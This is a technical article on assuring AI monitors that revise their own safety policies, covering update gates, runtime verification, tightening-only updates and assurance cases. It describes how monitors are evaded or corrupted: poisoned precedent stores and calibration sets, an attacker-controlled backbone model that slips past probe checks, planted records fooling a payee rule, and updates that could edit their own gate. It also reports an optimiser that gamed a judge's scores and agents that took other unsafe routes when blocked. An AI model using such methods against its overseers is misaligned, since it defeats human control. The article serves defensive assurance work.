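# Assuring AI monitors that change their own safety policies after deployment

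## What a self-changing monitor is and what has to be shown about it

An AI monitor is a system that inspects an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and allows, refuses or flags them. Its policy is the rules, stored precedents, prompts, thresholds or model weights that determine its decisions at a given moment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that most monitors are static, meaning they keep the rules, prompts or classifiers they had at release. A self-changing monitor revises its policy while in use. It collects failures, drafts a change and puts it into force. Each such change is an update. Engineers justify trust in a monitor largely by testing it before release, but after an update those test results describe a policy the monitor no longer uses.

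Suppose a company's staff use an office agent, a language model that reads files on the shared drive and sends email for them. A monitor inspects every outgoing email. At release, its only rule is to refuse any email that carries a file labelled confidential to an address outside the company. In the third week, the agent attaches a confidential list of planned price cuts to an email for a supplier. Nobody had labelled the list, so the monitor lets the email through. An employee reports the leak. The monitor then writes itself a new rule to refuse any email that carries a file from the finance folder to an outside address.

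The unlabelled file is realistic. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts worry about how much that includes, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026).

The new rule would have stopped the leak, but it also blocks an email sending the quarterly accounts to the company's outside auditors. This is a false positive, a harmless case that the monitor blocks. It is also a regression, because the old policy decided the case correctly and the new one decides it wrongly. The new rule still allows the agent to copy the price list into the body of an email, which is a miss, a harmful case that the monitor lets through.

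A monitor can do well on one kind of error and badly on the other. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) ran the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 on 520 attack prompts and 520 harmless ones. It missed 41 of the attacks (7.9%) and flagged 224 of the harmless prompts (43%). Slater also tested a GPT-4o judge on 200 harmful and 200 harmless exchanges, and it missed none of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the harmless ones. A claim that an update "stops more leaks" is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate.

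### The adaptation loop

Software that adjusts itself in use is older than language models, and most of it follows one design. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) splits such software into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and an autonomic manager, which observes that work and changes how the element does it. The manager's four stages are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and all of them draw on shared knowledge, so the design is called the MAPE-K loop. Later writers call the two parts the managed system and the managing system. According to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the managed system serves the users, while the managing system deals with "concerns about the domain concerns".

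In the office example, the managed system is the part of the monitor that decides on emails under the current policy. The managing system is the part that reads incident reports and writes rules. The agent, the staff and the files are the environment. (The loop's monitor stage shares a name with the AI monitor, but it only gathers data.)

| Part of the loop | General task | Office example |
|---|---|---|
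| Monitor stage | Gathers data on the managed system and its environment | Collects the email log and the employee's report |
| Analyse | Decides whether to adapt | Finds that an unlabelled finance file reached a supplier |
| Plan | Works out the change | Drafts the finance-folder rule |
| Execute | Carries the change out | Installs the rule |
| Knowledge | Holds what the stages share | Stores the rules, past incidents and test cases |

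Other divisions are possible. Slater, who built a language-model monitor on this loop, treats the component that enforces the policies as the execute stage, which makes the language model behind it the managed system. The choice affects what evidence is needed, because it determines whether a new rule counts as an ordinary adaptation or as a change inside the managing system.

On either division, a self-changing monitor differs from most self-adaptive software because the thing being adapted is itself a safeguard. A web service that adapts badly to heavy traffic slows down, and its operators notice. If the office monitor adapts badly, it may let a confidential file through and, because of the same fault, raise no alarm.

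The closest precedent is in access control, the software that decides who may open which resource. Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey (2019), in *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures*, treat that software as the managed system and compare three ways of running it. Static control checks only a user's rights. Dynamic control also considers circumstances such as the time of day, but chooses from existing rules. Self-adaptive control writes, changes or removes rules while the system runs. Testers can in principle go through all the rules of a dynamic system before release, but not those of a self-adaptive system, because some of them do not exist yet. Montrieux and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that a change made to resist one attack does not leave the system more vulnerable.

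Assurance also has to cover both the resulting policy and the process that produced it. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) separate the criteria for the two and add that the requirements must hold before, during and after an adaptation. The period during adaptation is easy to overlook, but emails keep arriving while the monitor swaps its rules, and any that arrive when neither the old rule nor the new one is active go unchecked. The monitor therefore needs a predefined fallback, such as holding all outside mail until an approved policy is in force.

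### What an update can change

A written rule is the narrowest thing to change. Anyone can read the finance-folder rule, and a program can list the past emails for which it would have changed the decision. But rules can interact badly. Suppose one update lets finance files go to the auditors, and a later one treats everybody copied into an auditor's email thread as part of the auditors' team. Each update looks reasonable alone, but together they allow the accounts to go to any outsider whom somebody copies into the thread. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's open problems that safety properties that hold for each update separately may not hold when the updates are combined.

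The monitor could instead store the price-list email as a precedent and compare new emails with it. Which emails the precedent affects then depends on what the similarity search retrieves, and nobody can tell that from reading the stored case. Attackers can also corrupt the store. *Membrane* (2026) reports that, in tests of one such memory, planting false feedback at a rate of 20% raised the share of harmless requests refused from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker with direct write access to the store raised it to 32.1%.

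A threshold is a single number, but moving it shifts every borderline decision at once. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rescored saved verdicts, changing only the severity level that triggers a block. On familiar kinds of task, the stricter setting cut successful attacks on the initial guard from 19.63% to 3.18% but raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 3.55% to 14.58%.

People can read a prompt without being able to tell how it will affect the model's behaviour. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a language-model judge's prompt and replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the test software silently filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That default happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.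 The selection step then promoted the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the fault.

Changes to a monitor's weights are harder to check than changes to its written rules. Retraining produces no list of altered lines to review, and it can change how the monitor handles cases unrelated to the new training data. For example, a new rule about finance files doesn't affect how the monitor handles medical records, but retraining it on finance leaks might. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that self-training weakened models' safety even when the data they had generated for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

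Changing the judge that labels failures has the widest effect, because the judge sets the standard for every other update. A stricter judge can assign more risk to a system that has not changed, and a judge adapted to the system's own outputs can become more lenient. Gong and colleagues call this problem evaluator drift. They propose saving versions of the system and scoring the same version with both the old judge and the new one, so that any difference in scores comes from the judge.

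Because changing some parts affects much more than changing others, it makes sense to require different amounts of evidence for each. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) does this for an agent's prompt, memory, skills, permissions and guard policy, which it keeps as separate files. The guard policy governs how the agent interprets safety warnings, and a single false positive or miss is not enough to justify changing it.

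### Changing or freezing

The case for letting a monitor change is that its designers cannot know at release every attack and local norm it will have to handle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, 2026), which describes a guardrail that retrains on failures from live traffic, reports that new attacks appear within days. Not knowing local norms is just as much of a problem. For example, no vendor could have written into the product that a particular company keeps its price lists secret but lets its auditors see the accounts. *VEPA* (2026) states more generally that safety and security policies are rarely complete before deployment.

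The case for freezing a monitor is that the version in use is the one that passed the tests, so the test evidence still applies to it. A frozen monitor also does not learn, so nobody can corrupt it by poisoning its feedback, and an investigator looking into an incident has only one policy to examine.

Even when a monitor is frozen, its inputs can change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and then replaced the language model with a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A standard accuracy measure did not reveal this because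 it records only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, and that ordering had barely changed.

Resetting the threshold on a stored collection of harmless prompts restored the intended rate. But the reset is also an update, and an attacker can exploit it. The procedure places the threshold so that 1% of the stored prompts score above it. If an attacker adds a few harmful prompts with very high scores to the collection, they take up that 1%, and the threshold moves above the scores of nearly all other prompts. With ten such prompts in a collection of 1,000, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. So a company that prefers to freeze its monitor still has to be able to check occasional updates.

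### The questions for the evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. For the office monitor, the claim might be that it lets through at most one confidential file in a thousand and stops at most 1% of harmless emails. An argument written only at release does not stay true of a system that changes. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls for people and the system to keep producing evidence for as long as the system runs, and for the argument to be updated before the system starts doing anything the old argument did not cover. An assurance case whose evidence the system renews in this way is called a dynamic assurance case. For software built on the MAPE loop, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*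 (2017) lists the main sources of this evidence as model analysis, simulation, testing and formal verification, both at design time and during reconfiguration.

The natural place to require evidence about a monitor that rewrites its own policy is the update gate, the check that a proposed update must pass before it affects decisions. Five questions arise there.

Evidence that the new policy is right has to come from cases that were not used to write it. Blocking a repeat of the price-list email shows only that the monitor has learned to block that email. The company wants to protect confidential files in general, including those in other folders and those pasted into the text of an email.

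*Did the update break what worked?* Kephart and Chess outlined a system that runs a regression test after an upgrade and returns to the older version if it finds errors. The test will find the auditors' problem only if the test cases include an email to the auditors. Returning to the older version may also not be enough. In a preliminary experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), undoing the visible change to a self-modifying agent did not restore its earlier behaviour. If the office monitor stored precedents or retrained while the finance rule was in force, deleting the rule will not remove the precedents or undo the retraining.

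Assurance has to show that a long series of updates stays within limits. Suppose the gate accepts any update that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Fifty accepted updates can then raise the rate from 1% to 6%, and a gate that compares each policy only with the one before it will not detect the total increase.

*Can the feedback be trusted?* *LiSA* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which failures are sparse and feedback comes from occasional user reports. Those reports probably overrepresent cases where the monitor was too strict, because staff complain when it blocks an email they need but can't report a leak they don't notice. A monitor that follows complaints will therefore tend to become more lenient. Faults in data processing can also corrupt honest feedback. In one of Wahi's systems, which reviewed contracts, a faulty data pipeline had marked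 a contract as compliant although it lacked the required tax clauses. The reviewing agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge counted the flag as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

*Can an update alter its own gate?* An update to the office monitor might delete the auditors' email from the test cases, or exempt later updates from testing. Older work on self-adaptive software seldom had to face this problem because, as *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018) points out, ordinary MAPE systems do not adjust their own loop. For systems that can, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate does not stabilise anything if the system can edit all of it. Gong and colleagues want changes to judges and update procedures to be approved by an authority that the proposed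 update cannot modify or replace, though people dispute whether that authority must be human. In Wahi's design, no component both proposes a change and applies it. All of this calls for a fixed core, meaning the parts of the monitor that no update can change, such as the gate, the log and the fallback.

A tamper-proof gate may still test for the wrong thing. Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the new version of the underlying language model but leaves the probe, the threshold and the checks unchanged. For one of three targeted categories of harm, the attacker reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either of the two automatic checks. A further check, added afterwards, exposed the attack by using harmful prompts that people had already labelled in all three categories.

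## Proofs and runtime checks: what can be guaranteed about a monitor and its replacement

Tests at an update gate cover only the cases someone thought to include. For some rules, engineers can prove that a monitor will let no violation through, whatever the agent does. Each proof covers one fixed rule, so when a self-changing monitor replaces that rule, it is hard to know how much of the proof still holds.

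### Checking a running system against a rule

The proofs come from runtime verification, which checks the record of a running system against a formal requirement. Suppose the company with the office agent adopts a rule that after the agent reads a confidential file, it may not email an outsider until someone approves.

An engineer first decides which events matter. This rule needs *read* (the agent opens a confidential file), *send* (it emails an outsider) and *approve* (a manager gives permission). The ordered record of these events is the trace. The engineer then writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

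□(read → (¬send W approve))

The square means "at every point in the trace", the arrow means "if this, then that", ¬ means "no", and W means "until, if that ever happens". Under this formula, one approval covers any number of emails until the agent next reads a confidential file, which the English sentence leaves open. A company that wants a separate approval for each email needs a different formula. Few managers can write temporal logic, so *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) lets people state a requirement in structured English and generates the formula from it.

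A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them. The automaton for this rule starts in Clear and has two other states, Locked and Error. A read moves it to Locked, and an approval moves it back to Clear. A send in Clear changes nothing, but a send in Locked leads to Error, which the automaton cannot leave. The monitor need not store the trace, because the current state records everything about the past that the rule depends on. Checking therefore takes little time and memory. Carwehl and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds per event on an Arduino Mega, a hobbyist circuit board with 8 KB of memory.

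*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes four verdicts: a trace satisfies or violates the rule, and that verdict is either final or provisional, depending on whether later events can change it. A trace that stops in Locked provisionally satisfies the office rule. Once the agent has sent an email from Locked, the violation is final. Another rule might require the agent to confirm every refund to the customer. A trace with an unconfirmed refund violates this rule provisionally, because the confirmation may still come, and no unfinished trace can give a final verdict on it. Finding out how often a rule fails, rather than whether it fails, requires other methods, such as probabilistic model checking.

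### What a monitor can enforce

Runtime verification by itself only detects violations, whereas runtime enforcement prevents them. In Cassar's *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), the enforcing monitor stands between the system and its surroundings and stops or changes an action before it takes effect.

Which rules a monitor can enforce depends on what it is able to do. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) restates a result from the computer scientist Fred Schneider's 2000 analysis, that monitors that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite trace. The office rule is a safety property, but the refund rule is not. A halting monitor has to decide whether to stop the system based on the trace so far. If a rule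 is not a safety property, some behaviour breaks it without the violation ever being certain at any point in the run. The monitor must then either let that behaviour run or halt some other run that would have obeyed the rule.

A suppression monitor is less drastic than one that halts the whole agent over a single email. It drops the forbidden action and lets the rest continue. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) proved that suppression can enforce every safety property in the logic they studied, and they gave a procedure for building the monitor from the property's formula. In their running example, a faulty server sometimes accepts a second request before answering the first, and a monitor suppresses the extra requests.

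Edit automata, which Jay Ligatti and colleagues introduced, can also insert actions, and they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, such a monitor could send the missing refund confirmation itself. However, according to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can recognise. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the same theory to text, checking each piece of a language model's streamed answer before the user sees it.

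Cassar names two standards for an enforcing monitor. It is sound if the rule always holds in the monitored system, and transparent if it does not change runs that already follow the rule. Soundness alone is not enough, because a monitor that refuses every email is sound but useless.

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant event. If the office agent can also open the price list through a synchronised copy on a laptop, the read never enters the trace and the automaton stays in Clear. The monitor must also be able to block every route by which the email could leave, including a calendar invitation with the file attached. It must also act in time. Xiao and colleagues point out that withholding a tool's result from the agent does not undo what the tool has already done.

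In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) meet these conditions by placing the monitor between the agent's planner and the program that executes its tool calls. The monitor tries each call on a copy of the system's state and carries it out only if the rules permit the result. They also warn that a single call can make several facts true at once, and that a monitor that records these as successive events will misjudge every time limit in its rules with no visible sign.

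### Replacing a rule in the middle of a task

Suppose the agent reads the confidential price list at 10:00. At 10:01, an update changes the rule so that only a finance manager can approve. At 10:02, the agent tries to email the supplier. Nobody has approved anything, so both the old and new rules forbid the email. Whether the monitor blocks it depends on how the company installs the update.

| Time | Event | Restarted monitor | Monitor that keeps its state |
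|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the price list | Locked | Locked |
| 10:01 | The update takes effect | Clear | Locked |
| 10:02 | The agent emails the supplier | Allows the email | Refuses the email |

The restarted monitor enforces the new rule correctly on the events it has observed, but these no longer include the read. Neither rule is at fault, and testing either one on complete traces would not reveal the problem.

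Carwehl and colleagues built their method for this problem. It edits the existing automaton and keeps its current state instead of discarding the automaton. Events wait in a queue, and the update enters the same queue as a special event. The monitor therefore checks everything before the update against the old rule and everything after it against the new one, so a rule is always in force. Five patterns define the permitted edits: changing a deadline, replacing one event with another, adding a required response, removing one, and splitting an ordered series of responses into independent ones. Each pattern also specifies what happens to the current state, including which state replaces it if the edit deletes it.

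The main example is a body sensor network, in which a hub collects a patient's vital signs. When the hub asks for data, the thermometer and then the pulse sensor must reply within two seconds. If a doctor adds a glucose sensor while the hub is waiting, a restarted automaton returns to its initial state and waits for the next cycle, leaving the current one unchecked. The edited automaton keeps its record of which sensors have replied and requires one more reply.

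Carwehl and colleagues tested the automata's accuracy only with fixed rules. On 180 artificial traces, which a generator based on the Timescales benchmark produced for nine kinds of rule, the automata found every violation and raised no false alarms. To measure speed, the team made 3,000 changes in each of ten runs. An edit took 1.01 milliseconds on average and a restart 5.11, so editing was over five times faster. They then demonstrated the method by making five successive changes to the sensor network. They acknowledge that they had no independent standard of correctness for verdicts after a change, so confidence in those verdicts rests on the definitions of the patterns. Three of the five patterns apply to only one type of rule. For an agent that takes seconds to choose its next action, the benefit of editing is that it preserves the monitor's state, since saving four milliseconds hardly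 matters.

A person still decides which requirement has changed and how, and the software then generates and installs the edit. The team considers fully automating that decision difficult and possibly undesirable, but a monitor that drafts its own rules makes the decision itself. They also note that a formal rule may not match what people meant by it, and correct editing would not reveal the mismatch.

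Keeping the state also fails when the new rule depends on something the old one did not track. Suppose the update extends the rule to every file in the finance folder, and the agent opened an unlabelled finance file at 10:00. The old automaton did not count that as a read, so it is in Clear, and a new automaton that keeps this state starts in the wrong one. Replaying the complete history through the new automaton before it takes over fixes this. Replay is feasible because, as Xiao and colleagues show, the same automaton gives the same verdicts on a recorded trace as on a live one. But it requires a log of all the agent's actions, including those that no current rule mentions. The log must be part of the fixed core so that no update can trim it.

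A replay may also show that the agent has already broken the new rule by doing something the old rule allowed. Carwehl and colleagues note, for example, that shortening a deadline can produce an immediate violation. The company can let tasks already under way finish under the old rule, or hold them for a person to review. It has to choose before the update arrives, because the automaton can only output Error.

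### Updates that only tighten

One kind of update preserves everything that engineers have proved. Write T(P) for the set of traces that a policy P permits, and S for the set of traces in which some safety property holds. The first policy, P₀, enforces the property if every trace it permits is in S, that is, T(P₀) ⊆ S. Now let an update replace P₀ with a policy P₁ that permits only traces that P₀ permitted. Then

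T(P₁) ⊆ T(P₀) ⊆ S,

so P₁ enforces the property too. The same step works for P₂, P₃ and every later policy, and the argument never mentions how many updates there have been. It also covers all the safety properties that P₀ enforced, including any that nobody wrote down.

The guarantee therefore avoids the problem Gong and colleagues raised, in which updates that are safe separately become unsafe in combination. In the example of the auditors' email thread, both updates permitted something new, whereas updates that only remove permissions cannot create a new one, however many are applied.

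The proof assumes that the new policy is applied to the whole trace. At 10:02 the restarted monitor judged a trace that contained only the email. Both the old and new rules permit that trace, but the real trace began with a read. If the new policy starts with the full history, a switch in the middle of a task is safe. Either the history already breaks the new rule and the monitor allows no further steps, or the old rule would also have permitted every further step the monitor allows.

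A program can check whether an update tightens a policy. *Progent* (2025), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, does this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the new policy allows any tool call that the old one did not. If it does, the update is an expansion. Otherwise it is a narrowing. This check covers every possible call, which no set of test cases can do. In one example, an update that limits Slack messages to a single recipient is a narrowing, and one that adds new tools is an expansion.

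*Progent* compares single calls, which is enough if a policy judges each call independently of earlier ones, since a narrower set of calls can only produce a narrower set of traces. For rules about order, the check has to compare automata. It runs the old and new automata side by side on the same events and looks for a reachable pair of states in which the new one allows an action that the old one refuses. For the finance-manager update, the dangerous pair is "old Locked, new Clear". Every finance manager's approval also counts as an approval under the old rule, so whenever the new automaton returns to Clear, the old one does too. The two can therefore never reach that pair, and the update is a tightening. A restart at 10:01, however, puts the automata into that pair, so this check would also catch a faulty installation.

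The guarantee doesn't cover updates that loosen a policy, which a monitor needs to correct its own false positives. For example, the finance-folder rule blocks emails that send the accounts to the auditors. Any fix has to permit an email that the current policy refuses, so it fails the check even if it is sensible. A company that accepted only updates that tighten the policy could never correct a mistaken refusal.

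Each tightening can also block more legitimate work. A policy that refuses everything passes the check, because it permits no trace that its predecessor refused. Solvers can detect the extreme case, in which no agent could satisfy all the rules together. Xiao and colleagues test a rule library for this and, if it fails, report the smallest groups of rules that conflict. But rules can be consistent and still block most legitimate work, so the gate also needs a list of tasks that every policy must allow.

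Permitting fewer traces does not necessarily reduce the number of harmful ones in practice, because the agent reacts to refusals. A survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, describes a study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions. Because the agents switched to other unsafe routes, however, in most settings they finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. Those routes were open before the blocking began, so the study does not contradict the proof, which limits what an agent can do but not how often it does it. The finding comes from a single study, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues call for independent replication.

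Refusing an action can itself cause harm. If an agent has opened an account for a customer and a new rule then stops it from setting the password, the account stays exposed. In the body sensor network, an update that blocks messages to outsiders might also block the alarm that calls an ambulance. The old policy allowed that alarm but did not guarantee it, because a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot make one happen. The check would accept the update, and every safety property that the old policy enforced would still hold. The company therefore needs an explicit list, kept in the fixed core, of messages that no update may block.

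### Rules about an agent's tool calls

Language-model agents are unpredictable, but they act on the world through tool calls, each of which has a name, arguments and a place in a sequence. Runtime verification requires only this information, so the proof does not depend on how the agent arrived at the call.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that applies the theory directly. Developers write rules such as "before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the extended trace could still satisfy the rules. If not, the model has to generate a different call. The paper proves that if the trace satisfies the rules before a call, it still does afterwards.

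Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, plus 17 added adversarial tasks for each. It raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. With open-weight models, conformance averaged 37.79% without a guardrail, 73.8% with a language model judging the agent's output (DynaGuard), 82.27% with an earlier rule language (AgentSpec) and 100% with Agent-C. The share of tasks that the agents completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

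The proof implies full conformance, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the theory and that the agent can still work under the rules. The result applies to the rules as the developers wrote them, and it assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C checks a call. The proof also assumes that the trace so far satisfies the rules, which may no longer be true if a rule changes in the middle of a task. If the trace already breaks the new rule, no further call can repair it, so the solver will reject every call that the model proposes. Rejecting them all prevents further violations, but it can leave a customer's refund half finished.

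Xiao and colleagues compared automata with the usual alternatives on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven customer-service fields, with 40 tasks in each. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
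| Automata (Xiao and colleagues) | 90% | 98% |

When the team switched the agent to a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while the automata's rate stayed at 98%. This is a considerable advantage for assurance, because the company can change the agent's model without losing the evidence for the monitor. However, the benchmark favours the method, because its procedures already come in a structured form that translates easily into rules.

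Results are much weaker when the rules are generic and the records are poor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an established runtime-verification program. The runs came from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks that chain individually harmless tool calls. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider that false-alarm rate suitable for choosing runs for human review but too high for automatic blocking.

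On STAC, four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 attacks, so the logic was not the weak point. The problem was that users in AgentDojo give one instruction at the start and never speak again, so no run contains an approval. A rule that forbids payments without approval then forbids all payments, and a list of suspicious tool names would have worked as well. In recordings from τ-bench, where the user stays in the conversation, 52.5% of the runs contained an approval before the agent changed any data. Correcting two faults in the keyword matching that turns tool names into events also raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to any rule.

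Rules that used the history helped where the history was informative. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. It cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. An attacker can write to that history, however. One planted line that looked like an account record made the attacker's account pass as known in 94% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The team then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped the attack without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions of the rule behave identically on ordinary runs, so an update gate without adversarial tests could let the insecure version replace the secure one and show no regression.

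Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. Of these, 15 check plans before the agent acts, 8 check while it acts, 6 check afterwards and 9 have no defined moment of checking. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Checking at runtime is the most mature way of enforcing rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. The survey rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at its lowest level of certainty. Its counts are approximate, because a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. It classifies studies by stage, timing and formal basis, but not by whether the rules can change in use.

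### Conditions that a model has to judge

The three events in the office rule differ in how easily a program can recognise them. For a *send*, it compares the recipient's address with the company's own domain. For an *approve*, it checks that a logged-in manager pressed a button. VEPA's typed events and parser likewise give the rules definite facts to work on. A *read* is harder to recognise because it depends on whether the file is confidential.

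If "confidential" means that the file carries a label, a program can check for the label, and the proof guarantees that after a labelled file is read, no email goes to an outsider without approval. The price list had no label, so the monitor could have satisfied this guarantee while the prices went to the supplier. If "confidential" means that disclosing the contents would harm the company, in practice a language model or a trained classifier has to judge them. The proof then covers only the files that the model or classifier flagged.

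The automaton can magnify the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless files, and a task requires the agent to read 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, and one false flag is enough to lock outgoing mail. If the agent instead reads one confidential file and the classifier misses it, the automaton stays in Clear for the rest of the task.

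Studies of agents find the same limit. About 29% of the STAC attacks are harmful because of what a text says, and Kekatos and colleagues say that rules about actions cannot catch them. The same five rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe cases in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which much of the harm comes from bad advice or leaked private information. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% of the unsafe cases in R-Judge. They derived their rules from the collection's own list of risks, and those rules also match patterns in text. The cases they missed also depended on meaning.

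One response is to keep the two kinds of evidence apart. In the simulation study that places the monitor between the planner and the tools, Kekatos and colleagues check the order of actions, their location and the meaning of texts separately, then combine the verdicts. The verdicts include degrees of uncertainty, so a component that only estimates the meaning of a text cannot definitively refuse an action. A reviewer can then tell whether a blocked action broke a provable rule or only looked suspicious.

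Updates make the separation more important. If the monitor retrains its classifier, the written rule stays the same, and a solver that compares the two versions will report no change. Yet the update may have added some permitted traces and removed others, because the new classifier may miss files that the old one caught and flag files that the old one didn't. The tightening check is valid only if the meaning of every event stays fixed. Adjusting a threshold on an unchanged classifier is still easy to analyse, because a monitor that flags more files as confidential permits less. But if a model also judges whether a manager's message counts as an approval, accepting more messages permits more, so whether a threshold change tightens or loosens the policy depends on where the judgement enters the rule.

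The guarantee can survive retraining if the old classifier stays in service and the monitor treats a file as confidential when either the old or the new classifier flags it. Every file the old classifier caught still locks outgoing mail, so the update can only make the monitor stricter, and nobody has to understand what retraining did to the weights. This requires the company to keep the old classifier exactly as it was, including any language model underneath it, since Shire and Kim found that a frozen probe can behave quite differently when the model beneath it changes. Each update also adds computation and false alarms, and after ten updates eleven classifiers read every file. Removing any one of them may permit emails that the monitor used to refuse, so the evidence for removing it has to come from tests.

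## Case studies from self-adaptive software: checking every new configuration

Tests are one way to check an update that no proof covers. Another, common among engineers of self-adaptive software, is to model the system, calculate how it would behave in each new configuration, and compare the result with requirements that stay the same. Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and colleagues present an end-to-end method for doing this, called ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*.

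### Writing the argument down

ENTRUST produces an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to diagram such arguments. A diagram starts from a goal, the claim the engineers want to establish. A strategy breaks the goal into smaller goals, and each smaller goal leads to a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Other parts of the diagram record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

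Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues, in *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a news website that should answer every request within two seconds. In outline, their argument runs:

- Goal 1: the site answers within two seconds at loads of up to 10,000 requests per second.
  - Strategy: build one version for normal load and one for high load, and switch between them.
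    - Goal 2: the normal version answers within two seconds at up to 5,000 requests per second. Solution: performance analysis and component tests.
    - Goal 3: the high-load version does so at 5,000 to 10,000 requests per second. Solution: performance analysis and component tests.
    - Goal 4: the site switches versions within one second of a change in load.

Goal 4 is needed because the site adapts. If the load jumps from 3,000 to 7,000 requests per second, the site briefly runs the normal version under a load it was not built for, and neither Goal 2 nor Goal 3 covers that period.

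Engineers can also mark a GSN box as a placeholder to fill in later. ENTRUST relies on such placeholders because much of its evidence does not exist until the system is running.

### What ENTRUST settles before release

The main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures a property of the sea, such as its temperature, with three sensors. Operators cannot reach it during a mission, so it has to deal with failing sensors alone. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

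- R1: take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- R2: use at most 120 joules on the sensors per 10 metres.
- R3: if several configurations meet R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy and travel time.
- R4: if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, reduce the speed to zero.

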